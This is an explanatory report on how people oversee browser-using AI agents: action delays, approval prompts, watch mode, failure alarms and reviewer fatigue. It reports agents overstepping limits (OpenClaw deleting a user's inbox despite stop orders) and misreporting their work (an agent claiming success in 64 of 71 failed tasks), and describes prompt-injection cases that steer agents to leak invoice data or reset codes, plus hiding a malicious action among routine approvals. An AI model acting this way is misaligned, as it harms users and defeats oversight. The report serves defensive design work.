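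With GPT-4o, a small amount of human work almost doubled the success rate. People stepped in when the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work or made an obvious mistake, such as clicking "Customers" while looking for an order. A viewer can spot a mistake like that from a highlighted button alone.

The experiment doesn't show how much the five-second delay helped, because the researchers did not test a version without it. The benefit may have come mostly from being able to take over at all. They also did not count how often someone objected too late. The users had built the system themselves and knew what to look for. With so few tasks, the six-point lead over a person working alone could easily be due to chance. Both models are also now old.

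At 6.4 agent steps per task, a five-second delay before each step also adds 32 seconds of waiting, most of it before clicks that nobody would want to stop.

### A time budget for one click

To stop an action, the user has to complete several steps before the agent acts. Suppose an outline appears around "Place order" and the agent clicks two seconds later. A user who is already looking at the screen has those two seconds to complete every step.

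| What has to happen | Time it takes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the customer | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| The customer reads the address | 1.0 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| The customer decides it is wrong | 0.8 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| The customer clicks "Stop" | 0.7 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| The signal reaches the agent's browser | 0.4 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

The agent places the order while the customer is still deciding, and the stop signal arrives 1.3 seconds too late. A faster connection wouldn't let the customer stop the order in time, because reading, deciding and clicking alone take 2.5 seconds.

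If the agent holds the click for five seconds, the same customer can stop it with 1.7 seconds to spare, so they can look away for at most that long after the outline appears. Someone who glances at the live view once every 20 seconds, at moments unrelated to what the agent is doing, has only an 8.5% chance (1.7 / 20) of looking in time. A short hold therefore helps people who are already watching but does little for those who check occasionally.

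Some products need a longer hold than this. On H Company's platform, a user's message takes effect only at the agent's next step, so the hold would also have to cover the time left in the current step.

### Watching, noticing and stopping

Enough time is only one of the conditions. As in the earlier estimate of what watching is worth, the user also has to be watching and has to recognise the mistake:

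chance of stopping a mistake = p(watching) × p(noticing, if watching) × p(stopping in time, if noticing)

Suppose, again for illustration, that these chances are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09, so the user stops 9% of mistakes and the other 91% go through. The result is lower than any of the three chances because a mistake gets through if any one of the conditions fails.

By the same calculation, a preview that holds the action and raises the chance of stopping it in time from 0.6 to 0.9 brings the overall chance to only 13.5%, because the user still isn't watching most of the time. If the agent instead waits for an answer, the chances of watching and of stopping in time might both rise to 0.95, which would bring the overall chance to about 45%. The main weakness would then be that people look at the request without seeing what is wrong with it.

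### Morae waits for a choice

Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues built for blind and low-vision people, waits for the user instead of running a countdown. Screen readers present a page piece by piece, so a five-second countdown could end before the user reaches the relevant words.

Morae has to decide when to pause. At each step, it goes through three stages:

1. It first carries out the actions that reveal the options, such as searching for sparkling water and sorting by price.
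2. It generates and answers questions about the request, for instance whether several products fit or whether a date is missing.
3. If something is unclear, it checks whether it has gathered enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. If so, it pauses. Otherwise, it collects more information first.

During a pause, Morae builds a small form with labelled buttons and text fields. For a flight, the form might let the user choose the date and class of travel, and show the defaults that apply if the user doesn't change them.

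Peng and colleagues tested Morae's pauses on 256 tasks, half of which required one. Morae paused at the right step in 69.8% of the cases that needed it, compared with 59.1% for Operator. Of Morae's pauses, 59.7% were correct, about the same as Operator's 58.7%. The test was strict because it counted a pause one step too early as an error, even if the user could have made the same choice then.

The pauses helped Morae on tasks that needed one, where it succeeded 65.6% of the time and Operator 50.8%, but hurt it on tasks that didn't, where it succeeded 44.8% of the time and Operator 55.5%. In the study with ten blind or low-vision people, participants completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, so the help with choices apparently outweighed the needless interruptions.

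One participant was happy to let the agent work alone but expected others to want more pauses. Cheng, Liang and colleagues also found that needs varied in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, a study in which a researcher secretly played a web agent for 20 people in normal, error-prone and risky runs. Peng and colleagues suggest scoring how much each step needs a pause, with a lower threshold for pausing on payments than on scrolling.

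Morae's method is best at finding open choices. It is less likely to help when the agent has misread a page, because the agent may find nothing unclear and continue.

### What should an approval prompt show?

A permission prompt that pauses the agent until the user answers gives the user time to decide, but the user can still approve a mistake. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

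The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests like this one. Each person used one of four prompts and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
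| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last prompt quoted the user's instruction and had a note above the buttons explaining that the attachment came from the raw rows. It didn't label the request as harmful, so participants still had to judge that themselves.

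Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weaker. The adjusted reduction from the plain log was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval, a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either prompt.

Even with the simplest prompt, the median decision time was more than three times CowPilot's five-second delay, and participants given that prompt approved over half of the harmful requests. A short delay can let someone catch a click on the wrong button, but it probably doesn't give them time to work out what is in an attachment. People would presumably decide faster about their own pizza order than about an unfamiliar company's invoices, but they would still need time to read an address, a total and a delivery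 date.

A statement of consequences is also only as accurate as the record behind it. Hossain and colleagues generated their statements from a separate log of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account. In another test, their software flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions. For harm that built up over several steps, it flagged 69 of 80 with a complete log and 51 of 80 with part of the log missing. If such software misses a harmful step, the prompt may reassure the user about it.

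Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers were probably more alert than people who have grown tired of harmless prompts.

### ChatGPT Wallet as a preview

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November 2026, shows users of the company's dots a payment review before a purchase. The review describes much of what the purchase will do, including the items and the total, while an outline around a "Pay" button would only show where the agent was about to click. The purchase also waits for the user's approval, so they can't miss the chance to stop it by looking away.

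The review covers the payment better than the rest of the order. OpenAI's list of details omits the delivery address, the arrival date and the cancellation terms. For the coffee subscription, an accurate total of €14 could be misleading if the items don't show that the shop will charge €14 again next month.

Approving a purchase also doesn't guarantee that it goes through, so someone who approves a train ticket and puts the phone away may end up without a ticket. OpenAI warns that "approval alone doesn't confirm an order" and tells users to check the merchant's confirmation.

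Wallet also limits the damage without relying on the user's attention. It gives the shop a substitute card number, which hides the real one from both the shop and the agent. The card's usual protections still apply to qualifying disputes. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether the substitute works only for the approved amount, which would matter if the total changed after the review.

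### Predicting the next screen

To judge an ambiguous button such as "Continue", the user needs to know what clicking it will do. Researchers are training models to predict this. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) explains that some models describe the next screen in words or as a rough sketch in text, while others generate a picture of it or the web code to draw one.

*PrecogUI* (2026) predicts only the type and position of the boxes on the next screen. This is enough to detect some problems before the agent acts. If a large box would cover several buttons, a pop-up is probably about to appear. If the layout would hardly change, the click probably won't work. But the researchers acknowledge that this second rule can misjudge confirmation dialogs, where the layout may barely change even when the click is important.

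It is also unclear how much these predictions help. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, using 3,000 steps from recorded phone tasks. At each step, an agent proposed up to three actions, and the researchers checked whether the chosen one matched the recording. The agent's first choice matched in 43.8% of cases. When Claude Opus 4.8 chose among the actions with the help of predicted screens, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points. A model trained to score the actions directly, without predicted screens, reached 50.1%.

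The researchers then trained a second version of the scoring model that also received the predicted screens. Its ability to rank matching actions above the others changed by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The current screen and the proposed action seem to contain most of the information a well-trained model needs. A person hasn't trained on thousands of labelled examples, so they could still learn something new from a predicted screen.

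*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) argues that people should see several possible futures before they approve a step. In its example, an agent proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The user sees that this flight has a 30% risk of delay and that a later flight without that risk costs $50 more. This is more useful than a picture of the airline's next page because it shows a consequence the user might not have considered. He and Lim haven't tested the idea with users, and they warn that the simulations may be wrong and that comparing many futures takes effort.

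*Foresee* (2026), a related study, suggests that such previews would need to connect a possible consequence to something the person can check or change at that moment. Participants followed instructions for their own tasks with the help of generated previews, some of which showed what would happen if they made a mistake. Making that connection was the main difficulty. A picture of a pizza arriving at the wrong office, for example, would help the customer only if it also led them to the address field.

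### When the page changes after the preview

A preview can be correct when it appears and wrong by the time the agent acts. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four ways this kind of timing can defeat an agent. A ticket sale provides an example of each:

- **Missed.** A warning that the price will rise disappears before the agent captures the screen.
- **Stale.** The new price is already on the page, but the agent is still working from an earlier screenshot.
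- **Invalidated.** The agent commits to a click at the right price, and the price changes before the click reaches the site.
- **Late.** The click arrives after the sale has ended.

In one comparison, an agent succeeded in 96% of trials when its opportunity to act stayed open, and in 29% when the opportunity could pass while it was reasoning. The agent saw the same changing screen in both. In another test, the agent had to click a moving balloon. At higher speeds it always missed, because it aimed where the balloon had been. When the software moved the planned click to the balloon's latest position, the agent hit it every time without responding any faster.

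Giving people time to object makes the first part of this problem worse, because the page can change while they decide. The fastest balloon moved 16 pixels a second, so it would travel 80 pixels during a five-second hold. On ordinary pages, an advertisement can push a button down or a seat can sell out in that time. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* warns that even a short delay between checking a page and acting on it can cause an error.

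If "Place order" has moved down the page, the agent can update its click without asking the user again. But if the total has risen from €18 to €24, that click would place an order the user hasn't approved. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact action and checking again if its details change. For the pizza, that would mean a new prompt when the size, address or total changes.

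### Pausing, stopping and taking over

A pause holds the agent where it is, and a stop ends the task. Neither undoes what the agent has already done, and a takeover doesn't either. Stopping an agent partway through a task may also leave the user worse off than letting it finish, for example if it has cancelled a traveller's flight but hasn't yet booked the replacement.

After a user takes over, the agent has to continue from a page the user has changed. CowPilot therefore records the user's clicks, typing, scrolling and page changes. A language model then removes irrelevant movements and rewrites the rest as the kinds of actions the agent uses. When the user presses "resume", the agent receives this list of actions, which makes it less likely to repeat or undo the user's work.

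OpenAI chose privacy over information for ChatGPT agent, which captured no screenshots during a takeover. OpenAI says the agent then tried to continue from where it had left off, but sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the user to take over a second time. In the current cloud browser, according to OpenAI's help page, a username and password entered in the sign-in form go straight to the remote browser, and the model doesn't see them.

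Leaving a takeover unrecorded is clearly right when the user enters a password, but it is less helpful when the user makes a correction. If the pizza customer changes the address during an unrecorded takeover, the agent's next screenshot may show the new address but not who entered it or why. It would help if the customer mentioned the change in the chat.

Takeover also has to work when the user needs it. When MacStories tested the cloud browser in August 2026 on websites that require a login, it found several faults, including the frozen interface. The reviewer couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. Some sites blocked the login, and sometimes the login panel never appeared. The feature worked better on an iPhone, where the reviewer took over and solved a CAPTCHA after several attempts.

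This was one reviewer's experience with a new feature, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since. The agent was waiting for help each time, so the failures only delayed and frustrated the reviewer. A frozen screen would be more serious if the agent were about to send a message.

### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an agent had deleted her email while she tried to stop it. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that she was running on a Mac mini and had told to "confirm before acting". "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces the post.

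The main events are well supported, though the evidence comes from Yue herself. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that her thread included screenshots of her instant messages ordering the agent to stop. The number of emails deleted is less certain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, in a summary marked as AI-generated. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a conference speaker as saying that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

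Yue had first tried the agent on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Ahmed reports that her real inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the test, and mentions "compaction effects". Compaction shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can process at once, and an instruction to ask first can get lost. Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

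Yue was following events through messages, not a live view, but her case is still evidence about the last part of the probability chain. She was paying attention and recognised the problem while there were still emails to save. Seeing the deletions more clearly would have made little difference, because her orders to stop had no effect.

Both of Yue's safeguards depended on the agent following instructions. A confirmation rule is safer in the software that carries out the agent's actions, where it doesn't depend on the model's memory. A stop button should cut off the agent's access to the browser or mailbox instead of sending it another message. Yue could physically reach the Mac mini her agent was running on, but someone whose agent runs in a remote browser doesn't have that option. If the stop button fails, they may have to end the agent's session on each website it is using.

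## Can the system tell people when to look?

A stop button helps only if the user knows something is wrong. Most people watch an agent's browser for only part of a run, so they depend on the product to tell them when to look. OpenAI required users of its earlier agents to stay at the screen on sensitive sites, but its current cloud browser relies on permission requests instead. Researchers have also built alarms that go off when a run starts to look wrong.

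### How watch mode worked

In Operator, watch mode covered particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT agent in more detail:

1. The agent reached a sensitive context in its visual browser, such as an email or bank account that the user had logged in to.
2. Watch mode came on and stayed on for the rest of the run.
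3. The user had to remain active and keep the ChatGPT conversation open.
4. If the user became inactive or left the conversation, the agent paused automatically.

OpenAI did not explain how it judged inactivity or how long it waited before pausing. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), Atlas warned the user that a site was sensitive, and the agent paused if the user moved away from the tab.

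In an addendum on the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI (2025) listed watch mode as a safeguard against model mistakes and prompt injection. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also listed it as a safeguard against users who ask for something harmful. Watching seems least useful against these users, since they want the harm, though having to watch would make it harder for them to run many such tasks at once.

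An example from OpenAI shows how watching could help against prompt injection. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant, and a malicious comment on a web page tells it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another site. A person watching might wonder why a restaurant search had led to a reset code. This may also be why watch mode stayed on after the agent left the inbox, since the agent would hand over the code on the next site.

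In OpenAI's tests of the visual browser, the model resisted 95% of attempts to distract it with irrelevant instructions, but only 67% of attempts to make it fetch private data and pass it on. These figures exclude the other safeguards, so they don't show how many attacks would have succeeded against the whole product. Watch mode applied only to the visual browser. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it would have come on if the agent had read the same inbox through a direct connection.

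### Did it come on when it should?

In OpenAI's published tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 91% of the actions that required it, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate. OpenAI gave no such figure for how often watch mode recognised a sensitive site or paused when the user left.

Two people tried watch mode in Atlas within days of its launch. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, tested it on GitHub and an online banking site, but neither site seemed to trigger it. The agent kept navigating after Willison switched to another application.

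That last observation is ambiguous, because the tab may have remained active inside Atlas while another program was in front. GitHub also may not have counted as a sensitive site. The bank is harder to explain because OpenAI used banking as an example of a sensitive site, but Willison didn't say whether he was signed in.

Orland (2025) did see the warning on Gmail in *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us*, a test for Ars Technica. A message over the page read, "Sensitive: ChatGPT will only work while you view the tab." Orland did not report leaving the tab to see whether the agent would pause. The warning therefore appeared on at least one important site, but these tests can't show how reliably watch mode came on or whether the pause worked as described.

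### Present but not watching

Orland wanted the agent to collect contact details from a week of email and thought the warning "kind of ruined the point". He noted, though, that a user could still play a game on a handheld console. Someone doing that could meet watch mode's requirements without ever looking at the agent.

OpenAI compared watching an agent on a sensitive site to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. The comparison also shows the rule's weakness, because a driver can hold the wheel and look elsewhere. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 agent systems, makes the same point about watch mode. It adds that a product must recognise sensitive sites reliably without interrupting people too often.

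In the earlier illustration, a person who watched 30% of the time stopped 9% of mistakes. If watch mode made them look all the time, they would stop 30%, or 15% if they kept the tab open but looked at it only half the time. The 30% figure may be optimistic for a long task, because people get worse at spotting problems the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement).

Developers could check attention more directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, and tracking whether users disagree with the agent less over time. Less disagreement could mean that people have stopped checking or that the agent has improved, and planted errors would help show which. In a live browser, though, a planted error would have to be harmless if the user missed it. For instance, a developer could show a fake request to pay the wrong shop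 but could not let the payment go through.

### Permission instead of watching

The cloud browser has no such check that the user is present. It relies on confirmation prompts and three settings for site access ("Always ask", "Auto approve" and "Always allow"). OpenAI also lets users allow or block a particular site, which overrides the general setting. Allowing a site does not remove the confirmation prompts for consequential actions on it.

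| | Watch mode | Site permission | Confirmation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | On a sensitive site and, in ChatGPT agent, for the rest of the run | Before the agent opens a website | Before a consequential action |
| What the user has to do | Stay on the tab or in the conversation | Allow or refuse the site | Approve or refuse the action |
| If the user is away | The agent pauses | The agent waits only if it has to ask | The agent waits at that action |
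| What can get through | Anything the user doesn't notice | Mistakes on an allowed site | Actions that ChatGPT doesn't consider consequential |

Someone could give Orland's email task to the cloud browser, on an email site it supports, then allow the site, sign in and turn off their phone. The agent could then read a week of messages, and if one contained a prompt injection, nobody would see the agent follow it. A request to open an unfamiliar site might still reveal the attack, but under "Auto approve" the user sees that request only if ChatGPT flags the address as suspicious.

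OpenAI said in the system card that it might revisit watch mode as its other safeguards developed. The three OpenAI products that had watch mode are gone, and the help page for the cloud browser mentions no requirement to watch. A strict watch mode would fit badly with ChatGPT Work, which, Ars Technica reported, OpenAI promotes as able to stay with a project for hours. Feng and colleagues argued for regulating features like watch mode because developers might otherwise remove them for convenience or under market pressure.

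Anthropic's Claude Code can also use a browser without asking about each site. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions start in "auto mode" unless configured otherwise. In that mode, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block most browser actions. If it allows one, the Chrome extension usually skips its own check of the site. By default, the classifier blocks actions that could send page content or credentials to another site.

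There is no clear evidence that any current product still requires people to watch, though other companies may require it on particular sites.

### An alarm for runs that look wrong

An alarm would let people leave and call them back only when the agent seemed to be in trouble. The agent is a poor source of such alarms. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, and it fully solved 290. In 64 of the 71 failures, it reported success at the end, and it never reported failure.

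CURA is a separate program that monitors the agent from outside. At each step, it combines six signals, including how much text the agent has produced, how unusual the step is compared with successful runs, and how often the agent's reasoning contains phrases such as "going in circles". Together they give a score, S, which is higher when the run looks more like a failure. CURA keeps a running total, W:

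Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold, 16.97 in the main setting. If the agent keeps struggling and every step scores 2.5, W rises by 2 each time and sets off the alarm at the ninth step. A single strange screen that scores 5 raises W only to 4.5, too low to set off the alarm, and nine ordinary steps with a score of 0 bring it back to zero.

Kumar and colleagues used successful runs to set the alarm's threshold, so that they could be 95% confident that it would go off in no more than 10% of such runs. It went off in 6.6% of successful runs and 42.3% of failed ones. In the failed runs it caught, the warning came a median of 31 steps before the end. A simpler alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34% of failures at a similar false-alarm rate, which means that much of the first alarm's ability to detect failures came from failed runs tending to be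 longer.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, and only for runs like those used to set the threshold. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. The 31 steps are also counted back from the end of the run, so the alarm can come after the damage. An agent could send the wrong email at step 5, struggle with a spreadsheet at step 20 and set off the alarm at step 30.

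CURA did worst where the agent failed quickly and without obvious signs. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in document tasks. In one document task, the agent correctly followed a plan that contained wrong assumptions, so its behaviour looked normal. An agent that accepts an old delivery address would look similarly normal.

### Who answers the alarm?

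Kumar and colleagues next had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, respond to the alarm. They reran 70 of the failed tasks with the alarm on a more sensitive setting, and it went off in 38. Each time, Claude examined the task, the plan, the recent steps and a screenshot. It could then give the agent a short correction or make it plan again, up to twice per run. The agent solved 23 of the 70 tasks, though the researchers note that normal variation between runs could explain 13 of these.

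This doesn't show that a person would have intervened well. A person called back from another room would first have to work out what the agent had been doing, and CURA couldn't identify what was wrong. When the researchers tried to predict the type of failure from the same kinds of signals, their results were close to chance. But the owner of the pizza account would know which address was right, and Claude might have no way to know.

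False alarms can also do harm. The sensitive setting flagged 46 of the 290 runs that had originally succeeded. When the researchers reran those tasks with Claude on call, eight failed, either because of the interventions or by chance. Stopping the agent at every alarm was worse. In a test with about 10% false alarms, it reduced the share of solved tasks from 80% to 72%.

### A reviewer who gets tired

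Confirmation prompts have a similar problem, because each one uses some of the user's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when the reviewer tires. An AI model gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score. The agent carries out actions below a chosen score without asking, and the rest go to a reviewer, whose reliability depends on the number of requests so far:

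reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests − C))

C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. By the 50th request, the chance of catching one has fallen to 50%, and from the 65th it stays at 20%.

If too few actions go to the reviewer, the agent carries out dangerous ones without asking. If too many do, the tired reviewer approves dangerous ones. The safest policy lies somewhere in between:

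| Requests before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with many routine ones. With C at 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that sent 26% of routine actions to the reviewer never let the malicious action through at that point.

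Turan says clearly that this is a model, not a measurement of people. The formula assumes that reviewers tire, so with enough requests it is bound to produce some version of this result. It also leaves out rest, so it describes one long session better than a household that gets two requests a day. It assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, but in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who made only 12 decisions each approved at least 24% of harmful requests.

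The figures also depend on an unusually dangerous set of actions. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. Most clicks in a browser are harmless, so the safest share to review would probably be much lower than 64%.

### Clicking through requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they deal with permission requests from agents, mostly coding agents. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107:

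- 47.7% reported that they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% skimmed them.
- 20.6% approved them by default.
- 33.6% had become less careful over time.

One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third read requests closely at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar.

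These are self-reports, so the true share who approve without reading is probably higher. But about 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People can evidently save their attention for risky requests if they can tell which requests are risky.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show fatigue, because the approvals would be sensible if 93% of the requests were harmless. They describe a more worrying experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

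Fatigue can also distort later decisions if a product learns from earlier ones. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Someone who clicked "allow" 20 times because they were in a hurry may not want the agent to stop asking.

### How sensitive should an alarm be?

In CURA's main test, about 61% of the alarms were correct, but the agent had failed in one in five runs. With a more reliable agent, most alarms would be false. Suppose an agent fails in 20 of 1,000 tasks, and CURA flags failed and successful runs at the same rates as before. Suppose also each alarm takes a minute to check, the user's time is worth €15 an hour, and the user corrects half of the failures that CURA flags. The table shows the result for three settings.

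| Limit on false alarms | Failures flagged | False alarms | Net benefit if a failure costs €5 | Net benefit if a failure costs €200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 24 | €7 | €557 |
| 10% | 8 | 65 | €3 | €828 |
| 20% | 12 | 156 | −€12 | €1,170 |

The strictest limit on false alarms is best when mistakes are cheap, because checking false alarms soon costs more than the failures. Users should accept many more false alarms when mistakes are expensive. This advice assumes that people respond equally well however often the alarm is wrong. If 156 false alarms made users so careless that they corrected only a quarter of the flagged failures, the benefit of the most sensitive setting would fall from €1,170 to €564, and the middle setting would be better.

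Even the middle setting would produce an alarm in only about one task in 14, which is unlikely to exhaust anyone. The greater danger is that people learn to dismiss the alarms, because nearly nine in ten would be false.

Greater sensitivity would probably do little to catch mistakes that leave no sign of struggle, such as the wrong pizza address. A confirmation prompt before every order would give the user a chance to catch that mistake, if it included the address. Someone who orders once a week might still learn to click through the prompts, but they would have far more time to read each one than a developer who gets a request every ten seconds.

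## Does a visible screen create misplaced trust or shift blame to the user?

A live view can affect users even when they aren't checking for mistakes. Watching an agent open pages and fill in forms may make users think better of its work. If the agent then gets an order wrong, the mistake may seem to be their fault because they could have seen it. Experiments support parts of both ideas, but most used search sites, hiring decisions or imagined bank loans, not browser agents.

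### The labour illusion

Some businesses, such as restaurants with open kitchens, let customers see the work that goes into a service. Researchers call this operational transparency. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested it in five experiments with simulated websites.

In the first, 266 people searched for the same trip on an imitation travel site. Some got results at once, and the rest waited 10 to 60 seconds. Half of the waiting conditions showed only a progress bar, while the others also showed a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found. Everyone received the same flights. People who watched the list rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

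In the second experiment, 118 people tried two sites that returned identical results, one instantly and the other after a wait. When the slow site showed the work it was doing, 62% of people preferred it with a 30-second wait and 63% with a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it at 30 seconds and 23% at 60 seconds.

The third experiment suggests that this had little to do with how much work people thought the site had done. One group read a list of about 100 sites, then waited 30 seconds with a plain progress bar, and estimated that the service had searched 53 sites. People who watched the running list estimated 28, yet they valued the service more (5.13 versus 4.49). Buell and Norton's explanation is that visible work gives an impression of effort, which makes people grateful. An agent that visits six pizzerias before ordering might benefit in the same way,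 even if it never compares their prices.

The effect reversed when people disliked the result. In the fifth experiment, a fake dating site gave every participant a match with a compatibility score of 96.4%, but the photographs varied in attractiveness. After a 15-second wait, people who had watched the site work valued it more than those who hadn't if their match was attractive (4.06 versus 3.05), but less if their match was unattractive (2.47 versus 3.23). If a pizza order fails but the customer reads "order placed", they can't yet see the bad result, so a good impression could last until the pizza doesn't arrive.

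These ratings measured how much people valued a service, not whether they would skip a check. Visibility can also improve the work itself. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay studied food services where customers and staff could see each other. Seeing each other contributed to a 17.3% rise in customer-reported quality, and throughput times fell by 13.2%. A live browser view is one-way, since the agent doesn't see the user.

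### Tests with AI

AI systems may get less credit for effort than people do. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people took an algorithm's slowness as a sign of effort but did not think better of its predictions, because they assumed that predicting was easy for it. Working through a checkout may look harder for an AI than making a prediction.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested streamed text instead of a streamed screen. They asked 752 people to decide whether a company should hire various candidates, then decide again after seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants earned money for correct answers. Some watched the AI's reasoning appear word by word, while others saw only a spinner. In the second half, the researchers also gave participants a rating of each candidate's personality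 and told them that the AI did not have it.

People should then have relied less on the AI, and they did, but the change was smaller when they saw the reasoning. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions without the reasoning and in 81.7% with the longest reasoning. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2% without the reasoning and 15.0% with it. Part of that difference may be because the reasoning had slightly helped people in the first half, which gave them a better start. Still, the experiment resembles the pizza order in one respect, since the customer there knows that they have left their old office and the agent lacks that information.

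In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 37 people supervised recorded agent runs through two interfaces. One had a chat and a screencast of the agent's applications. The other, TaskVM, showed the applications beside an editable list of the task's details, with progress reports and a way to return to earlier steps. Participants trusted TaskVM more (5.54 out of 7, compared with 4.36) and felt better able to stop and redirect the agent with it.

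Participants intervened successfully in 12 of 35 cases with each interface. The equal rates might suggest that the extra trust was misplaced, but the setup probably influenced who succeeded. By the end of the trials, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the screencast, one with neither and nobody with both, a split that would hardly ever happen by chance. The researchers treat the equal rates as a check on the setup, not as a finding about the interfaces.

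In the same study, people watching the screencast may have been overconfident, depending on how they understood the confidence rating. Before answering three questions about the state of the work, they were 70.8% confident on average. They got all three right only 9 times out of 20, so they were overconfident if they were rating their chance of doing that. But they answered 73% of the individual questions correctly, which is close to their stated confidence if they were rating their accuracy per question.

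Both interfaces displayed the agent's applications, so the study can't show how a visible screen affects trust. No experiment appears to have compared people's trust in the same browser agent with and without a live view.

### More trust or better judgement?

More trust is useful only if people place it in correct results. Suppose a user accepts 80% of an agent's correct orders and 40% of its wrong ones without a live view, and 90% and 50% with one. The user trusts the agent more, but the gap is still 40 percentage points, so they are no better at telling correct orders from wrong ones. They would be better at it if the live view had changed the figures to 90% and 20%.

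Some people seem to base their trust on checking. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, participants who checked the agent's steps more carefully trusted its output more, which is reasonable if the steps were correct. But in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the new interface raised confidence most among people who had missed an error.

People who come to trust an agent by checking its work can then check it less. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) followed 13 people as they used AI to plan work for a group of agents. As they gained experience, they trusted the AI-assisted editing features more and checked less carefully. Someone who closely watches an agent place its first five orders may rely on those checks instead of watching the next fifty.

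### When people see a mistake

A live view also gives people more chances to see an agent fail, which can lower their trust. In the user study for *ReUseIt* (2025), a system for automating web tasks, comments from two participants suggested that trust can collapse when an agent misreports its behaviour. A person who can see the page can more easily notice this than one who reads only the agent's summary.

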